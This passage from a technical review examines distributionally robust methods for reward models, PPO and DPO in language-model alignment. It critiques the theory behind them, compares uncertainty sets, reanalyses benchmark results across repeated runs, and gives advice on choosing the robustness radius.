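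TV weights usually break the last condition. The weight of the prompt with the highest regularised reward reaches zero once ρ is at least $1/n$, which is 0.125 with eight prompts in a weight calculation. Of the radii in the experiments, only 0.1 is below this threshold; the rest range from 0.2 to 1.0.

Changing the distance alone would not fix the theorem, because it requires a batch size $n\ge c/(q_{\min}^2\varepsilon^4)$, where $c$ collects the other factors. The $n$ weights sum to one, so the smallest, $q_{\min}$, is at most $1/n$. The requirement therefore implies $n\ge cn^2/\varepsilon^4$, or $n\le\varepsilon^4/c$. For small $\varepsilon$, no batch size satisfies this under any distance.

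Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic believe that χ² divergence could strengthen Theorem 2. It would help with the problem of zero weights, because at a χ² radius of 0.1 all weights stay positive unless some prompt's regularised reward is more than about 2.2 standard deviations above the batch mean. The conflict between $q_{\min}$ and $n$ would remain, so a stronger theorem needs a different argument as well as a different distance.

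They also remark that their reward-model result extends to nonconvex models, because Lemma 1 does not depend on the form of the reward. Training would then reach a stationary point, where the gradient of the robust loss is zero, but this may not be the best model without further assumptions about the shape of the loss. For TV, the problem with Lemma 1 also affects this extension. The extension also needs a bound on the error in the gradient, whereas Lemma 1 concerns the error in the loss.

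### Wasserstein and KL sets

Xu and colleagues offer two versions of robust DPO to guard against shifts in preferences, one with a Wasserstein set and one with a KL set. They note that Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic analyse only the loss, while their own analysis shows that the learned parameters converge, whichever algorithm minimises the robust loss. They describe KL and Wasserstein sets as more standard in large-scale alignment. However, their method covers only DPO and has no robust reward model or PPO.

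With $N$ preference pairs, their bound on the parameter error shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four times. The slower rate seems to come from the proof technique and not from robustness itself. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, derive the faster rate for both of these methods and for their own, which regresses on differences in reward. (They describe Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic as using Wasserstein distance, which is a mistake.)

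Wasserstein sets can include new prompts, but the practical algorithm only adds a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to small input changes. This penalty closely matches Wasserstein DRO only if the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, which makes the radius too small to cover a lasting shift in prompts.

The KL algorithm gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where τ is a temperature. No weight is zero, and nearly equal losses get nearly equal weights if τ is not too small. On the earlier batch with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0, the worst example gets half the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. Xu and colleagues use temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1, so by this formula the worst example gets nearly all the weight unless the losses are very close together.

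With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, their KL method at τ = 0.01 raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 0.62 to 0.75, and on difficult maths problems from 0.03 to 0.22. The score on a test of multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36. A low baseline may explain much of the improvement on the first two tests. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same model with ordinary DPO, using preferences from the same reward model but a different training recipe. Their model scored about 0.75 on IFEval and 0.20 on the maths problems, nearly the same as the robust model.

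KL and χ² sets can also be used to reweight segments of each response instead of whole examples. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) does this, gaining up to 4.4 percentage points on a set of competition maths problems and adding 16–17% to training time.

### Restricting what the adversary can change

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose DPO-PRO in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Unlike prompt-robust methods, it keeps the distribution of prompts and answers fixed and lets the adversary change only the preference between the two answers. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and answers, and that more data reduces uncertainty about both, but that disagreement and error in human judgements persist however much data one collects.

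It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first answer. Within a χ² radius ρ, the adversary shifts $q$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ against whichever answer the model currently favours. If the model favours the first answer and ρ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.8 becomes 0.67, while 0.99 becomes 0.96. The formula is exact and takes almost no compute. But if the data contain only one yes-or-no judgement per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the shift is zero and the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless one first smooths the labels.

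Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by having a language model compare the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. On clean data, DPO-PRO won at most 43.2% of comparisons, against 43.8% for ordinary DPO. Under heavy noise, which reversed each preference with probability 0.6, its best setting won 29.0%, against 27.0% for DPO. Most labels are wrong at that noise level, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage, whether or not it would cope better with realistic noise.

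Jian and Yang give a separate radius to each of three sources of shift: the mix of groups in the data, the prompts within a group, and the preferences for a given pair of answers. For preferences, the adversary may flip up to a share $\rho^S$ of the labels. When $\rho^S$ is below one half, the loss is lowest at a lead of $\log((1-\rho^S)/\rho^S)$, so a share of 0.2 keeps the model from becoming more than 80% confident. For prompts, the method searches for small changes to their numerical representations that raise the loss. A user concerned only with prompt shift can set the preference radius to zero, which the TV set over whole triples does not allow.

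For the mix of groups, the distance reduces to TV. Here TV avoids the problem in Lemma 1, because the adversary reweights a few large groups and cannot single out one rare example. But someone has to define the groups, and the error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the smallest group's size.

Jian and Yang sorted a dataset of emotional text into six clusters and changed the clusters' proportions at test time, which is close to the prompt shift that Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic study. With a model of half a billion parameters, average accuracy was 81.8% for ordinary DPO, 83.0% with group reweighting alone and 84.6% with all three protections. When they instead replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, accuracy was 83.2% for ordinary DPO and 85.5% for the full method. The Wasserstein method of Xu and colleagues reached 85.1% on the synonym test with a single radius, so most of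 the gain on that test did not require separating the three kinds of shift.

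## Choosing the radius and judging the results

A larger radius guards against larger shifts but also puts more weight on a few examples. No theorem gives the right value for a language model. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic looked for it by training Gemma and Mistral at TV radii from 0.1 to 1.0 and comparing the results with ordinary training.

### What the tests score

The scores are percentages of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. Each pair has a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and random guessing gets 50%. The in-distribution test is a held-out part of Unified-Feedback. The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are:

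- HHH-Alignment, about 220 pairs on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.
- MT-Bench, used here as a set of judged pairs of chatbot answers.
- RewardBench, which has four sections: Chat, Chat-Hard (trick questions and subtly different instructions), Safety and Reasoning (maths and code). Its average gives each section equal weight.

A reward model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the better answer the higher score. A policy doesn't give scores, so Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic count a RewardBench pair as correct if $\pi(y^+\mid x) > \pi(y^-\mid x)$, meaning the policy is more likely to write the better answer than the worse one. They state this rule only for RewardBench, but probably used it for the other policy results too. None of these tests measures the quality of the text a policy generates.

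The rule also leaves out the reference model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) normally scores a DPO model by how much training raised each answer's probability relative to the reference model, since that is the reward DPO trains. Dropping the reference for 14 models lowered their average scores by 4.5 to 18 points and their Safety scores by up to 49. Raw probabilities also penalise longer answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. This may be why the Gemma policies score only about 40 on Safety. The March 2025 version of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* wrongly called the raw-probability rule the usual one for DPO models, and the revised version calls it only a convention.

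### Reward models in one run and in five

The March 2025 version reports results from one Gemma reward model trained at each radius. The revision reports the mean and standard error over five models at each radius. The table shows RewardBench scores.

| Training | Average, one run | Average, five runs | Reasoning, five runs | Chat-Hard, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 |
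| ρ = 0.1 | 72.9 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.4 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 73.3 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 74.7 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 71.9 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 50.5 ± 5.6 | 33.6 ± 4.2 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 73.3 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 47.4 ± 7.7 | 37.3 ± 4.0 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 73.4 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 |

In single runs, every radius beat ordinary training, and 0.4 was best. Over five runs, 0.4 was more than 11 points worse than ordinary training, and the best radius was 0.2, which gained 0.6 points. The standard error of that gain is also about 0.6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

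The changes within sections are larger. At ρ = 0.2, Reasoning rises by 4.6 points (standard error 2.4) and Chat-Hard falls by 2.5 (standard error 0.7). The loss on Chat-Hard is therefore better established than the gain on Reasoning. The abstract on the ICML page for *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes an improvement on average and a marked improvement on reasoning, but does not mention the loss on Chat-Hard.

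The early runs at large radii did surprisingly well. At each of the four radii from 0.4 up, the single run beat the later five-run mean by 14 to 27 points, or roughly one and a half standard deviations. Four independent runs would very rarely all score that high by chance. The runs may have shared a random seed, and so the same order of training examples, or the training setup may have changed between versions. The revision attributes the drop at large radii to the very large class of shifts the model must withstand, but this doesn't explain why the first runs didn't show the same drop.

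The averages at large radii are also surprisingly low, and at ρ = 1.0 the mean is below the 50% expected from guessing. Tied scores may be one reason. When annotators disagree, a large TV radius can make it optimal to express no preference, which pushes the scores of the two answers together. RewardBench counts a tie as a mistake because the better answer must score strictly higher. Ties are most likely on the code pairs. Lambert and colleagues note that the two answers in these pairs often differ by only one or two tokens, and 16-bit arithmetic can round close scores to the same number.

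For Mistral, the RewardBench tables have no standard errors and seem to come from single runs. The average score is 79.3 with ordinary training, 77.6 at ρ = 0.1, 78.8 at ρ = 0.2 and 69.1 at ρ = 0.4, where mean accuracy on the six code subsets falls from 92% to 60%. The Chat-Hard score also falls, from 61.4 with ordinary training to 56.1 at ρ = 0.2. The whole drop comes from the four adversarial subsets, which include pairs where one answer is well written but responds to a slightly different prompt. The robust model does slightly better on the two ordinary subsets.

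### The maths subset behind the Reasoning gain

RewardBench's Reasoning section has 447 maths pairs, in a subset called math-prm, and 984 code pairs in six programming languages. Lambert and colleagues raise the weight of math-prm so that maths and code each count for half of the section. Math-prm therefore makes up an eighth of the overall average.

In the single Gemma runs, math-prm accuracy rose from 47.7% with ordinary training to 71.1% at ρ = 0.4, the 23.4-point gain that both versions of the paper highlight. Average code accuracy fell slightly, from 82.8% to 82.1%, so the whole improvement in Reasoning came from maths. Maths has an eighth of the weight in the overall average, so its gain added 2.9 points, equal to the entire rise in that average from 71.8 to 74.7. At ρ = 0.2, maths supplied about 7 of the 7.6 points that Reasoning gained. The revision has no subset scores for the five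 runs, so the maths share of the 4.6-point gain is unknown.

The maths scores are also erratic. They are 55.5, 61.7, 71.1, 55.3, 66.2 and 70.9 as ρ rises from 0.1 to 1.0. When Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic removed one source from the training data, the ordinarily trained model scored 56.6% on math-prm, while the robust model at ρ = 0.4 scored only 50.3%. With Mistral, ρ = 0.1 lowered the score from 51.0% to 39.8%, while ρ = 0.2 raised it to 57.9%.

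In each math-prm pair, the better answer is a reference solution written by a person, and the worse one is an incorrect solution generated by a model. *AceMath* (2024), a study of maths models, identifies the generator as GPT-4 and notes that the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model can therefore score well by preferring the terse human style without checking the maths. *AceMath* suggests that this partly explains why some reward models score above 95% on such pairs. Lambert and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also warn of spurious correlations in the format of its reasoning data.

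Robust training could plausibly change such a preference. Suppose a reward model has learned that longer answers are usually better. Its loss is then highest on training pairs where the annotator chose the shorter answer, so robust training gives those pairs more weight. The model would rely less on length, and its math-prm score would rise even if it were no better at judging maths. That robustness would still be useful, but it isn't better reasoning. The RewardMath benchmark could help distinguish better reasoning from less reliance on length, because GPT-4 rewrote its correct solutions and models also wrote the nine wrong answers to each problem.

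The policy results fit an explanation based on style. After ordinary PPO, Gemma ranks only 14.1% of the math-prm pairs correctly. In the rest, it assigns the wrong solution a higher probability, probably because text written by another language model is easier for it to predict than a terse human proof. In a separate set of DPO runs on 20,000 pairs, the score rose from 13.2% with ordinary training to 52.1% at ρ = 1.0, which is about what guessing would achieve. This increase accounts for 4.9 points of the 6.7-point rise in those runs' RewardBench average.

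### PPO

The gains from robust PPO are small. In the revised Gemma results, only ρ = 0.1 beats ordinary PPO on both OOD tests. It raises HHH-Alignment from 66.9 ± 0.5 to 68.1 ± 0.3, a gain of fewer than three pairs, and MT-Bench from 59.9 ± 0.3 to 61.6 ± 1.0. In-distribution accuracy stays at 59.8. At every other radius, MT-Bench is slightly below ordinary PPO. In the March 2025 version, a single run at ρ = 0.1 gained 4.9 points on MT-Bench, almost three times the revised gain.

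On RewardBench, a single run at ρ = 0.1 raised the average from 48.7 to 52.3. Math-prm accounted for 3.0 of those 3.6 points, while average code accuracy fell by about four points.

The policies' scores hardly change with the quality of the reward model. Over five runs, the reward models at ρ = 1.0 average 46.4 on RewardBench, yet PPO with a reward model of that radius is within half a point of ordinary PPO on all three other tests. The PPO runs may have used the earlier reward models, which scored much better. Alternatively, 5,000 prompts may be too few to change the policy much, in which case these tests are weak evidence about robust policy optimization. A score for Gemma before PPO would help settle this, but the tables don't include one.

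For Mistral, ordinary PPO scores 36.8 on Unified-Feedback, 42.1 on HHH-Alignment and 31.3 on MT-Bench, all below chance. Ordinary DPO on the same model scores between 67 and 76 on these tests. On MT-Bench, robust PPO scores 57.8 at ρ = 0.1, which is 26.5 points above ordinary PPO, but only 28.1 at ρ = 0.6, which is below it. The ordinary PPO baseline seems to have failed, so it would need better tuning before anyone could draw conclusions from this comparison.

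### DPO

DPO shows the steadiest gains. These are the Gemma results in the revised version:

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 61.3 ± 0.02 | 68.9 ± 0.2 | 61.9 ± 0.07 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 69.0 ± 0.0 | 62.5 ± 0.05 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 64.1 ± 0.8 |
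| ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 |

Performance on MT-Bench improves at every radius tested, by up to 3.3 points at ρ = 0.4. The text gives ρ = 0.5 as the best radius for MT-Bench, but no table includes it. Performance on HHH-Alignment barely changes until ρ = 0.8, where it gains 1.4 points, and then drops sharply at ρ = 1.0. These gains also shrank when the runs were repeated. The best single run in March 2025 had gained 7.0 points on MT-Bench.

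Mistral improves on all three tests at every radius from 0.1 to 0.8, though each result apparently comes from a single run. At ρ = 0.4, its HHH-Alignment score rises from 75.5 to 80.6, or about eleven more pairs judged correctly, and its MT-Bench score rises from 67.7 to 72.1.

In-distribution accuracy also rises, by up to 3.6 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Mistral. Protection against prompt shift can't explain this, because the held-out test has the same mix of prompts as the training data. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss on that mix, so if it had converged, reweighting could not lower that loss further, though accuracy could still differ. Ordinary DPO may not have converged after a single epoch, and emphasising hard examples may speed up training.

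If the raw-probability rule applies here too, it would favour any method that moves the policy further. A policy starts with the base model's ranking of each pair, and a wrong ranking changes only once training outweighs the original gap in probability. One could test this by training ordinary DPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate, until it matches robust DPO on Unified-Feedback. If it then also matched robust DPO on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, faster learning would explain the gains. If robust DPO stayed ahead on those benchmarks, that would be much better evidence of robustness.

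The reward models behave more as the theory predicts. In single Gemma runs, in-distribution accuracy falls slowly, from 76.5% with ordinary training to 75.4% at ρ = 1.0.

### Runs with related training data removed

Some of the training data is closely related to the tests. Unified-Feedback includes hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic, which also created HHH-Alignment. It also includes conversations from Chatbot Arena, which comes from the same researchers as MT-Bench. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic therefore trained more Gemma reward models, each without one of these two sources. These runs, each done only once, come closest to directly testing what happens when a domain is missing from the training data.

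Removing hh-rlhf lowered the HHH-Alignment score of ordinary training from 83.3 to 78.2, so here there was a loss for robust training to recover. Robust training at ρ = 0.2 scored 80.6, but a second ordinary run on the same filtered data, listed as the baseline for the χ² experiments, scored 79.6, which leaves a gain of one point. The two ordinary runs also differed by 2.2 points on MT-Bench (75.8 and 73.6), more than most of the reward-model gains in these experiments.

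Removing the Chatbot Arena conversations did not lower ordinary training's score on MT-Bench, which was 73.1 without them and 72.7 with the full data. Robust training scored below 73.1 at every radius.

The χ² runs, also without hh-rlhf, look slightly better at small radii. At ρ = 0.2 the RewardBench average rose from 73.0 to 74.5, with gains of about two points each in Chat, Chat-Hard and Reasoning, a more even pattern than with TV. However, the same model scored 78.7 on HHH-Alignment, against 79.6 for ordinary training. At larger radii the RewardBench average fell sharply, to 67.5 at ρ = 0.3 and 56.5 at ρ = 0.4, where code accuracy was only about 22%. Repeated runs would be needed before anyone could prefer χ² on empirical grounds.

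### How to choose ρ

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic don't measure how far the test prompts are from the training prompts, and they compare radii on the same tests they use to report results. Choosing the best of six radii this way exaggerates the gain. If the radius had no effect and each score contained independent noise, the best of six would still be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

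A developer with a sample of users' prompts can estimate the shift, for example by training a classifier to tell them from training prompts and testing it on new examples, half from each source. If the classifier's true accuracy is $a$, the TV distance between the two sources is at least $2a-1$, so 60% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.2. A distance near 1 would mean that the users' prompts are almost entirely new. Reweighting the training prompts can't reproduce such a shift, so collecting new data is likely to help more than raising ρ. Even a moderate estimate is only a guide, because minibatch training doesn't solve the exact problem that ρ defines.

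For reward models, the five-run results support starting with a TV radius of 0.05 or 0.1 and being wary of values above 0.2. DPO tolerated larger values in these experiments, so the best radius for a reward model may not suit a policy. The right radius also depends on the batch size. A developer who moves from 16 to 128 examples per weight calculation would need to cut ρ from 0.1 to about 0.013 to keep the same emphasis on the worst example.

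Repeated runs are essential, and five may be too few to detect small effects. Given the spread in the Gemma reward-model results, each method would need about 23 runs for a 0.6-point gain to be twice its standard error. At six hours a run, that would take more than eleven days on the eight-GPU machine. Looking for larger effects in particular domains may be more practical.

To find them, a developer can hold out whole domains, for example by training on every source in Unified-Feedback except one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each source. A random validation split can't show whether the model withstands a shift, because it has the same prompt mix as the training data. The final comparison should use a benchmark that played no part in choosing ρ. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides one with new human-written prompts, on which models score about 20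 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The paper also reports that its scores correlate strongly with performance in downstream use. People or a strong language model should also judge the answers a policy generates.

The worst domain matters as much as the average because the method is meant to improve the worst case. On RewardBench, both reward models score lowest on Chat-Hard, where ordinary training beats robust training at every radius tested. A developer who chose ρ by the lowest section score would therefore set it to zero, which is ordinary training.
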